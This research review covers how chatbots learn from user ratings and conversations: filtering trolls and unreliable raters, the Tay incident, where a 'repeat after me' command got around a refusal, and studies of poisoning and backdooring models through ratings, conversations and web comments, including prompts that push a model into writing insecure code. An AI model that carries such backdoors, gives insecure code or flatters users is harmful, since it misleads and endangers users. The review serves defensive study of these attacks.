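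The researchers then used an existing safety classifier to look for the poor messages. They compared its score for each message alone with a soft PURR score that also used the sender's other messages. Soft PURR did better at several values of α, which supports the idea that trolls are repeat offenders. Shuster and colleagues' observation that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another also supports it.

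But the test measured only whether the method could find poor messages, not whether removing them produced a better chatbot. A safety classifier is also unlikely to flag the 58% of poor messages that were not rude.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on the deployment data. They analyzed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022 and called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Just over a quarter met this low threshold, which takes only two flagged messages in a conversation of average length. Crowdworkers rated 75% of the human messages in standard conversations as good, but only 46% in adversarial ones.

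The ratings that people gave the bot differed much less. When users called a reply nonsensical, crowdworkers still thought it was good 54% of the time in standard conversations and 48% of the time in adversarial ones. For replies that users called off topic, the figures were 39% and 36%. Complaints in adversarial conversations therefore matched the crowdworkers' judgments slightly more often. Likes were less reliable there, as crowdworkers approved of 81% of the liked replies, compared with 92% in standard conversations. Some of that gap exists because the bot's replies were generally worse in adversarial conversations.

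People who abuse a chatbot often rate it honestly, so a developer who discarded the ratings of everyone who swore would lose a lot of useful feedback. Developers should instead judge each person's ratings by how reliable that person's past ratings have been.

Xu and colleagues applied per-user removal to 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would consider a reply good. Its accuracy was 80.7% with the raw ratings and 82.0% after per-user removal. Training on 22,928 annotations from paid crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered ratings to those annotations gave 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the paid annotations, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. Even so, the 1.3-point gain from filtering is small next to the 8.1-point gain from using paid annotations.

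Most wrong ratings may have come from honest disagreement rather than from trolls, in which case filtering out the trolls would not help much. Shuster and colleagues had earlier compared a sample of ratings with crowdworkers' judgments, which matched 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Those figures depend on counting a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it.

Training a small version of BlenderBot to imitate what users wrote lowered the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead gave 85.1%. The best approach, at 90.4%, was to label all of the bot's past replies with the reward model and train on those labels. Its score is inflated, because the same reward model produced the training labels and graded the replies.

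People judged 94.4% of the full-size BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. This doesn't show that the user-level filter works, because the default reward model had also learned from paid annotations and existing safety datasets.

### When most users are trolls

Cross-validation works only if helpers outnumber trolls, or at least if their labels outweigh the trolls' labels. If most users flip their labels, the models learn the flipped version, and the filter removes the helpers. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposes a method that can still work in this case, based on how testing organizations correct for strict and lenient essay graders.

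Several users rate each message, and a statistical technique called latent class analysis uses the patterns of agreement among them. It assumes that the messages fall into two clusters and that each user has a fixed probability of choosing "safe" for messages in each cluster. The algorithm estimates these probabilities, uses them to reassign the messages to clusters, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. It doesn't use the text of the messages.

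Suppose two helpers and three trolls rate an unsafe message. The helpers are right 95% of the time, and the trolls only 5%. If the helpers say "unsafe" and the trolls say "safe", a majority vote gets it wrong. But once the algorithm has learned how these five people behave, it can treat a troll's "safe" as evidence that the message is unsafe, as strong as a helper's "unsafe". The probability of these five ratings is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if the message is unsafe, and 0.05⁵, or less than one in a million, if it is safe.

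Ilagan tested this on 200 messages and 50 simulated users, with five ratings per message. When 90% of the users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When 90% were lazy trolls who chose at random 95% of the time, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Lazy trolls are right 52.5% of the time, so their ratings contain almost no information about the correct labels.

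The method needs quite a lot in return:

- More ratings. Five users rate each message instead of one, so the developer needs five times as many labels. Users may also object to strangers rating their private conversations.
- Enough messages per user. There must be at least twice as many messages as users. A larger pool of users with the same number of ratings per message made the results worse.
- Both labels from every user. The model can't handle someone who always answers "safe", so the developer has to drop safe trolls and unsafe trolls, along with any honest user who happened to see only safe messages.
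- An assumption about which cluster is which. The pattern of agreement shows that two groups of users oppose each other, but not which group is honest. Ilagan assumes that the larger cluster of messages is the safe one.

The last assumption is reasonable for the replies of a decent chatbot, most of which should be safe. But if it fails in a small batch of data, the method turns nearly every correct label into a wrong one. Ilagan did not have the computing resources to run Ju and colleagues' filters for comparison, so there is no direct evidence about which approach is better when most users are helpers.

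### From safety labels to preferences

The classifier in SafetyMix has 128 million parameters and sorts messages into two classes. Assistants that run on large language models learn more often from comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two responses. Developers use these choices for preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of response people chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each rater a reliability parameter as a common way to model differences between raters.

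Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a parameter β that runs from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for one who clicks at random to −1 for an adversary. If response A has a reward r_A and response B a reward r_B, the probability that the rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

When A's reward is higher by 2, an ideal rater chooses A 88% of the time, a random rater 50% and an adversary 12%. The algorithm estimates each rater's β and all the rewards together, without test questions with known answers. As in latent class analysis, adversaries' choices become useful once the algorithm has identified them. The formula also has the same ambiguity as latent class analysis, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

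Shejole and colleagues tested the method on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers had judged which of two faces was older. They added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all raters. Methods that estimated raters' reliability held up well, while those that ignored it deteriorated badly. Without added spammers, however, estimating reliability raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed bad workers. In simulations, accuracy fell when each worker made fewer comparisons. The researchers did not use the method to train a language model.

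Two other studies did train language models. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, build on ChatGPT's practice of sometimes showing a user two responses and asking which is better. They suggest generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response 74% of the time, a careful user will choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random will choose it in about 25. The developer can therefore estimate how attentive each user is without reading any prompts.

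In a simulation, 400 users made 50 comparisons each, which were used to tune Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the tuned model's win rate over the original in all four main tests, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. The best share to drop depended on how many users were careless, since too strict a filter leaves too little data. When both responses came from the same model, the filter could not tell which users were careless and the win rate stayed at 59%, although dropping the users who really were careless would have raised it to 67%.

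These results probably overstate how well the filter would work with real users. The simulated users were careless in the way the filter assumes, and none of them lied. The filter also assumes that careful users all prefer the stronger model about equally often, so it would misclassify a careful user who prefers the weaker model's answers because they are shorter.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used real annotators. One of their two datasets contains 10,461 comparisons from 227 people, with several people judging each pair. The researchers estimated a transition matrix for each annotator, similar to those in SafetyMix but with a third option for ties. They used the matrices to estimate which response was probably better, and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

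Across two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three methods of preference tuning, scores improved over ordinary tuning in 32 of 36 comparisons, usually by a few points. In one typical case, the win rate against GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply dropping the pairs that annotators felt least confident about gave 45.2%, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding close calls rather than from knowing which annotators to trust.

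This is the best evidence that estimates of individual reliability can help a language model. But the annotators were not members of the public who might be trolling. They mostly disagreed about which of two answers was more helpful, which is a different problem from deliberately reversed labels.

### Honest users removed in error

Every filter so far treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability. That is reasonable when a question has a right answer, such as which of two people is older. But as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, preference data usually has no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different responses. A filter may then remove people for having unusual opinions.

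Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this happens. They needed datasets that still included known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and earlier checks had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom were spammers.

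Three common filters often removed people who disagreed and left the spammers in. On the survey data, none of them classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. On the safety ratings, the two better filters helped slightly, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people, which left most of the spammers in the data because 15% of people were spammers. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings away from those of the honest participants.

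Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while honest participants varied theirs more. The filters did well on simulated spammers who clicked at random, which suggests that such simulations overstate how well filters work. Real spammers may be more like the safe trolls in SafetyMix. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence other than the labels, such as how long people spend on a task and whether they pass test questions. However, the spammers in both datasets were paid workers, and people who troll a chatbot for fun may behave differently.

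When trolls coordinate, a filter is more likely to remove honest users by mistake. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users rate one another's fact-checks and can exclude raters with poor records. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes simulations in which this filter removed almost all bad raters until their share reached a critical point, above which it failed. When the bad raters coordinated, most of those it removed were honest, even while it still caught many of the bad ones.

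Some developers have preferred to filter very little. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic collected preference data in 2022, it did not select workers by how often they agreed with others, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. This was probably sensible with paid workers whom the company had chosen for their sophisticated conversations, but it would be riskier with anonymous visitors.

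### Missing accounts and repeated retraining

To filter by user, a developer must know which labels came from the same person and have enough labels from each. Suppose a model's predictions conflict with 20% of an honest user's labels, and the filter removes anyone whose labels conflict at least half the time. An honest user with ten labels has about a 3% chance of removal, but one with two labels has a 36% chance. Huang and colleagues similarly found that most annotators with extremely low reliability scores had labeled very little. A developer could avoid this problem by giving new users an average score until they have labeled more.

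That lets trolls start again with a new account whenever their record gets bad. If a troll uses a new account for every message, soft PURR has no other labels to average and must rely on the message alone. Identifying people by network address, as WildChat does, causes the opposite problem. Everyone in a university or an office may share one record, so a single troll can discredit all of them.

Even datasets from paid annotators often don't record who gave each rating. One of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used had no annotator IDs, so they treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Scores still mostly improved, which suggests that the positions captured some real differences, but it's hard to say what the reliability of such a composite person means.

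Retraining can also make the filter worse, because the model used to judge users is trained on their labels. If enough wrong labels from trolls get past the filter in one round, the next model's predictions will match trolls' labels more often and helpers' labels less often, so the filter would accept labels from the wrong people. Alternatively, a slightly better model could catch more trolls each round. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would compound or correct themselves.

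Xu and colleagues ran a second round of training, which raised the share of replies that their reward model rated as good from 90.4% to 94.5%. But the new examples came from the chatbot, and the reward model that labeled them stayed the same, so trolls had no further chance to interfere. Shuster and colleagues also report gains from retraining on feedback that crowdworkers gave in earlier rounds. A real test would need several rounds of feedback from the public, with new paid annotations each round to check whether the filter still identified the trustworthy users.

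## How far can a deliberate attacker change a system that learns from users?

An attacker who poses as an ordinary user can change how a small model answers particular questions, sometimes with about a hundred bad ratings. Getting the model to make a false claim in answer to an open question is much harder. Most of the evidence comes from small models rather than commercial assistants. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous real case, but it is weak evidence because it is unclear whether Tay learned anything from the people who attacked it.

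### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft meant it for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) quoted Microsoft's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed what happened next. Users of the message board 4chan opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 that morning and spent several hours provoking it, with little lasting effect. At about 16:50, someone discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and instructions for doing this were on 4chan five minutes later.

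Tay had some filters. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark from Tay, received a polite refusal, and then got the remark by using the repetition command. Other people sent Tay pictures of Hitler to exploit a feature that circled a face in a photo and added a comment.

Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The company first said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft later apologized and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but Exploring Possibility Space complained that the apology did not mention the command that made Tay repeat users' words.

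In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, The Verge found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets copied what users had written. This copying required no learning, and Microsoft could have prevented it by removing the command that made Tay repeat users' words.

There is much less evidence that the abuse changed what Tay said to other people. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay absorbed hate speech until it produced more on its own. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, also treats this as fact. Its case study, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, says that attackers used the repetition command to skew Tay's dataset and that Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users. Exploring Possibility Space originally made the same claim but withdrew it after finding no evidence that Tay had later reused the text.

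Some offensive tweets did appear without the command. When asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais, for example, Tay brought up Hitler and totalitarianism. But Tay could have learned this before its release. *TayAndYou*, a blog post by a machine learning specialist, found that one of Tay's wittier replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. The post argues that many of the worst tweets had similar origins and that Tay may not have learned anything after launch.

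In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond took a middle position. He wrote that Tay did work users' text into its replies and tweets, but that "learning" was a poor word for recording and reassembling strings of words. Tay's logs could settle the question by showing whether phrases one user fed it later appeared in other people's conversations.

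Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers will quickly find and share a weakness, but poor evidence about what retraining does. A clearer case, though only an anecdote, comes from a developer quoted in Exploring Possibility Space. The developer's chatbot became racist a day or two after launch, and judging by the logs, one particularly vitriolic person was responsible. After several months of talking to other people, the chatbot was much less racist but still occasionally relapsed.

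### Poisoned conversations

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, tested the kind of learning that people attribute to Tay. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing misleading examples in training data on purpose. They attacked two small chatbots. One was DD-BART, which they built themselves, with 140 million parameters. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, a predecessor of BlenderBot 3. The experiment had four steps:

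1. Generate 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each chatbot, with other chatbots playing the users.
2. In some of these conversations, have a malicious program write toxic messages in place of the user's.
3. Retrain the chatbot to imitate the users' side of the conversations.
4. Send it 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 toxic messages, and count how many of its replies are toxic.

The attacker writes only one side of each conversation, but the chatbot learns to imitate that side. Developers train the chatbot on users' messages because training it on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes.

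Weeks and colleagues tried three sources of toxic messages: abusive tweets picked at random, a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, and a general language model told to be rude. Messages from the two models usually did more damage than the tweets, probably because they fit the conversation better. The table shows the share of toxic replies when the toxic chatbot wrote the messages.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, ordinary messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
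|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

With 1% of conversations poisoned, polite users would hardly notice a difference, but rude users would quite often get abusive replies. With 30% poisoned, DD-BART would insult a polite user in more than one reply out of five. Reaching 30% took 7,200 malicious conversations, which would be a lot to write by hand but which a program could easily generate. The true rates of toxic replies may be higher, because the classifier that counted them missed about a third of toxic text and rarely flagged harmless text.

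BlenderBot held up better. Weeks and colleagues suspect this is because its developers trained it on conversations that displayed traits such as empathy. It was also a larger model with a different design, so the comparison can't confirm this.

The researchers also tried to insert a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a message contains a particular trigger word. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of messages with the trigger and only 1.3% of those without it. A developer who tested this chatbot with ordinary messages would see little wrong. The same attack made BlenderBot give toxic replies to only 6% of messages with the trigger. That rose to 71% when the attacker's toxic messages were more alike, which would also make them easier to find.

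### Defenses against toxic training data

All the defenses Weeks and colleagues tested depend on a classifier that recognizes toxic text. The next table shows how often DD-BART gave toxic replies to toxic messages after an attack on 30% of its conversations. In the last column, the attacker disguised the toxic messages by replacing words with synonyms until a publicly available classifier stopped flagging them.

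| Defense | Plain attack | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Remove toxic training examples | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| The same, using Perspective, a common moderation tool | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Remove toxic training examples and filter replies | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Label examples as toxic or clean, then request clean replies | 6.6% | 33.5% |

The attacker did not need access to the developer's classifier, because messages that got past a public classifier often got past the developer's too. Filtering the chatbot's replies as well as its training data worked best, presumably because its own toxic replies were less well disguised than the messages it had learned from.

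Even the results for the plain attack somewhat overstate how well the classifiers detect toxic messages. The researchers had trained their own classifier on toxic language similar to the attacker's. When they trained it only on insults, it caught 70% of the attacker's messages in the DD-BART data, down from 97%. Perspective caught only 17% of toxic messages at its recommended setting, so the researchers made it stricter.

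The study did not model user accounts, so it could not test filters based on how much each user can be trusted. Such filters might work well here, unless the attacker used many accounts.

### Changing a model with prompts and ratings

Preference tuning seems safer than imitation. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists three common reasons for thinking so: many honest ratings should dilute a few malicious ones, preference tuning supposedly changes a model's tone and style rather than its knowledge, and users only rate the model's own responses, so they can't write the text it trains on.

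The attacker in the study is a single ordinary user who chooses the prompts and rates the responses, all of which the model writes. The attacker can't see or edit the training data, and their ratings are mixed in with other people's.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and further experiments checked the results on another 7B model, Qwen2.5. Each training set had 2,000 examples, with 200 (10%) from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. Training used KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

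User ratings can change a language model's factual claims as well as its style, because the same parameters determine both. When a response gets a thumbs-up, tuning raises the probability of the whole response, including any false statement in it. Some of this change carries over to similar prompts, including plain questions that other people ask about the same subject.

The attacker first has to get the model to make the false claim some of the time, because a response that never appears can't be rewarded. If the model already makes the claim every time, there is little left to reinforce. In a simplified case with only two possible responses, where the false one has probability p, the effect of rewarding it is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. The attacker therefore looks for prompts that produce the false claim about half the time and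 rewards only the responses that contain it.

Hillel and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker could write training examples directly. The result is an upper limit for the attack and doesn't measure what an ordinary user can do.

| What the attacker controls | Goal | Two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | False claims | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and ratings | Belief in an invented animal | 51% or 65% (5% before) | Mostly failed |
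| Prompts and ratings | False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Mostly failed |
| Prompts and ratings | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The two figures for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack, the stronger of which included the target question in the attacker's prompts. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because choosing between two options at random would score 50%. At 51%, the model had stopped rejecting the false claim but did not favor it, while at 65% it modestly favored the claim.

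The attack on factual claims mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it made the false claim 16% of the time, but a single user is unlikely to supply half of a large provider's ratings.

The exception was an attack meant to make the model write insecure code. The model left out a standard security check for server connections in 60% of open coding tasks. It could already write code with or without the check, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely. This is probably the most worrying result in the study, since the code still works and many users would never notice the missing check.

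General ability barely changed in these experiments, so a provider's routine benchmarks would probably not reveal the attack. The effect depended on the training method. For DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses, Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for two-option questions, relative to the untuned model, and 5% for open ones. This looks much weaker than the effect with KTO, though they call the two comparable.

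The researchers also tried the prompts on GPT-5, which produced the attacker's statement 43% of the time. Even a much stronger model, then, produces responses that an attacker could reward. The researchers did not train GPT-5, so this test doesn't show whether the ratings would change such a model.

### Do honest users dilute an attacker?

One person may be able to change a large service's model even when honest ratings far outnumber malicious ones. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false financial news, mixing malicious and honest ratings at a ratio of 100 to 10,000. The model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned data. They concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because the attacker's ratings all favor the same change, while most honest ratings concern something else and do not counteract it.

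Dilution by honest ratings should protect answers to common questions much better than answers to rare ones. Suppose a service collects 10 million honest ratings. If one in a million concerns an obscure topic, an attacker who submits 200 ratings on that topic easily outnumbers the ten honest ones. If a popular topic accounts for one in a thousand, it has 10,000 honest ratings, and the attacker's 200 make up only 2% of the total. Hillel and colleagues' test is closer to the rare case, because their honest ratings came from a general dataset, which presumably contained little about the headlines in question.

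The strongest evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

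They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A backdoor is the easiest case for an attacker, though. Almost no honest text contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the attacker's examples. Souly and colleagues' attacker also wrote complete training examples, which a user with only a thumbs-up button can't do. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, but the researchers did not test whether any would survive the full process of training a model to be a safe assistant.

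Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a target that honest text does discuss, namely which of two rival companies is better. They considered an attacker who posts comments on public web pages in the hope that developers will collect them as training data. They estimated that 3.4% of pages accept comments, that 71.9% of comments on those pages survive text extraction, and that 5.5% of the results pass quality filters:

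0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools.

The comments did shift the models' preferences, but clean instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues also held the share of poisoned text constant, so larger models were trained on more of it in total. Before instruction tuning, the effect was about the same at every size. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the effect should have grown with model size, unless it had already reached its limit. This suggests that dilution works better when honest text covers the same subject.

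Theory also gives the dilution argument some support. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds preference data may need a large amount of it to mislead a model. The paper also describes attacks that reverse a small, carefully chosen set of existing labels, but an ordinary user can't pick out other people's ratings and reverse them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a false preference affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than a false numerical reward would.

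The toxicity experiments can't show whether an attack's effect depends on the number of poisoned conversations or on their share of the dataset. Weeks and colleagues varied the share but kept the dataset the same size, so both rose together.

### How providers use ratings

A real service's exposure to such attacks depends on how its developer uses ratings. Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training signal came from trained annotators who compared responses. The team also built models to predict how users would react, but found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering.

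In the end, Meta used only two of these predictions, and only to help select training examples. One was whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and the other was whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. An attacker's ratings would therefore have to shift the prediction model first, and could then affect only which responses Meta selected for training. Meta also limited each character to 3% of the selected conversations for variety, but this would also hinder anyone who tried to flood a single character. The continuation signal is easier to abuse, because someone who stays to insult the chatbot counts the same as someone who is enjoying the conversation.

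Ratings can also make a model worse without any attacker. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude and found that users favorably rated conversations that could disempower them, for instance by undermining their judgment. Training on such ratings could create bad incentives, according to the paper, though it does not establish that any model has changed as a result.

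In April 2025, OpenAI published an account of how its model GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. Hillel and colleagues cite this as a risk of learning from user feedback. Filtering out trolls would do little to prevent sycophancy, because people who give a thumbs-up to flattery may be honestly reporting what they like.

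## Can feedback and votes from uninterested users be trusted?

Careless votes mostly add noise to a ranking of chatbots, while partisan votes can move a chosen model up several places. Feedback within conversations is harder to assess. A user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last answer, but training models on such messages has raised their scores on one test and lowered them on another.

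### Feedback in the next message

An uninterested user has little reason to click a rating button. Developers can avoid asking by using implicit feedback, which they infer from the user's next message. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to pack for a week in Norway. The next message might contain:

- Praise: "Perfect, thank you."
- A rephrased request: "What clothes do I need for Norway in January?"
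- A correction: "You left out gloves. Add them."
- A request for clarification: "What do you mean by a base layer?"

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses these categories and adds one for messages that point out a mistake without correcting it ("That's wrong"). It counts everything except praise as negative. This is questionable when users ask for clarification, since people also ask questions about answers they like. A user who has lost interest may also leave, and then there is no next message to interpret.

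The researchers hand-labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Feedback was common, appearing in 30 of the 34 second messages in the WildChat sample. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

Automatic detection worked much less well. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, GPT-4o-mini recognized the feedback with 81% accuracy. On whole conversations, its accuracy at separating feedback from other messages fell to 42%, and it found only 36% of the messages with feedback. These figures imply that about 67% of the messages contained feedback, so labeling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. GPT-4o-mini scored higher (55%) on the harder task of sorting messages into praise, complaints and everything else, so the 42% may be partly an artifact of how the test was run.

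Liu and colleagues nevertheless relied on this detector for their larger analyses. In each dataset, they compared 1,000 user messages that led to a praised answer, 1,000 that led to a complaint and 1,000 random ones. The messages before praised answers were slightly more toxic in both datasets. They read some of these messages and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were attempting a jailbreak and praised the model to encourage it to go further.

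A developer who rewards praised answers will therefore reward some successful jailbreaks, even if every user is honest. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, so praise there may more often mean that the model handled a demanding request well. Refusals explain few of the complaints, because they made up less than 3% of answers in every group.

### Training on complaints

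Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints because of the problems with praise. They had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of the replies that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original request. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. As a baseline, they trained directly on praise and complaints with KTO.

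GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from a benchmark called WildBench. These are the results of training on WildChat:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
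| New versions of random replies | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New versions of criticized replies, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New versions of criticized replies, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-bench score in three of the four combinations of model and dataset and left the fourth unchanged, but it lowered the WildBench score in all four. Mistral improved mostly by learning to imitate a better model rather than from user feedback, since even new versions of random replies helped it a great deal.

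Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. For example, if the traveler to Norway complains that the list should have been for a toddler, a model trained on the new list may start recommending diapers to people who never mentioned a child.

Another of their tests fits this explanation. They used a reward model to compare the two new versions of each criticized reply in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The version that took the complaint into account won 48% of the time when the reward model's input included the complaint, but only 19% when the input included just the original request.

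### Do language-model judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the language models grading the results fail to notice. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take 500 difficult questions and the answers of o3, a strong OpenAI model.
2. Have another model insert a mistake into each answer in four different ways, which gives 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts becomes a command to delete every account.
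3. Have a model revise each faulty answer, with and without a message explaining how to fix it.
4. Have a stronger model, which knows the right correction, check whether the revision fixed the mistake.

Gemini-3-Flash fixed 95.6% of the mistakes with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gained more, although the paper reports its gain as from 43% to 78% in one place and from 49% to 81% in another. Saying only that something was wrong raised the rate by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. So even a user who doesn't explain a complaint provides some information, as long as the complaint is true.

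The researchers then asked Gemini-3.1-Pro to judge which of the two revisions was better. For Gemini-3-Flash's revisions, it chose the one written without feedback 38% of the time and the one written with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the mistake, the judge chose that revision just 55% of the time.

The judge could recognize these mistakes under easier conditions. When it compared o3's original answer with the faulty copy, which was otherwise nearly identical, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Revisions, however, differ in many ways, and those written without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have distracted the judge. Models were worse at judging the mistakes they couldn't fix themselves. Gemini-3-Flash judged correctly 88% of the time for mistakes it could fix unaided,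 but 72% of the time for those it had needed feedback to fix.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. They first removed complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This removed about half of the feedback. With the remaining complaints, Gemini-3-Flash resolved 89% of the problems, up from 70% without them, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53%, up from 26%.

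The experiment with inserted mistakes is convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and human checks largely agreed with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.81). The test on real complaints is much weaker. Agreement with humans was only 0.24, and the automatic check measured whether a revision had addressed the complaint, not whether the complaint was right. If a troll had called a correct answer wrong, a revision that changed the answer to match would have counted as a success. The study shows that accurate feedback is useful but hardly tests feedback from people who are careless or lying.

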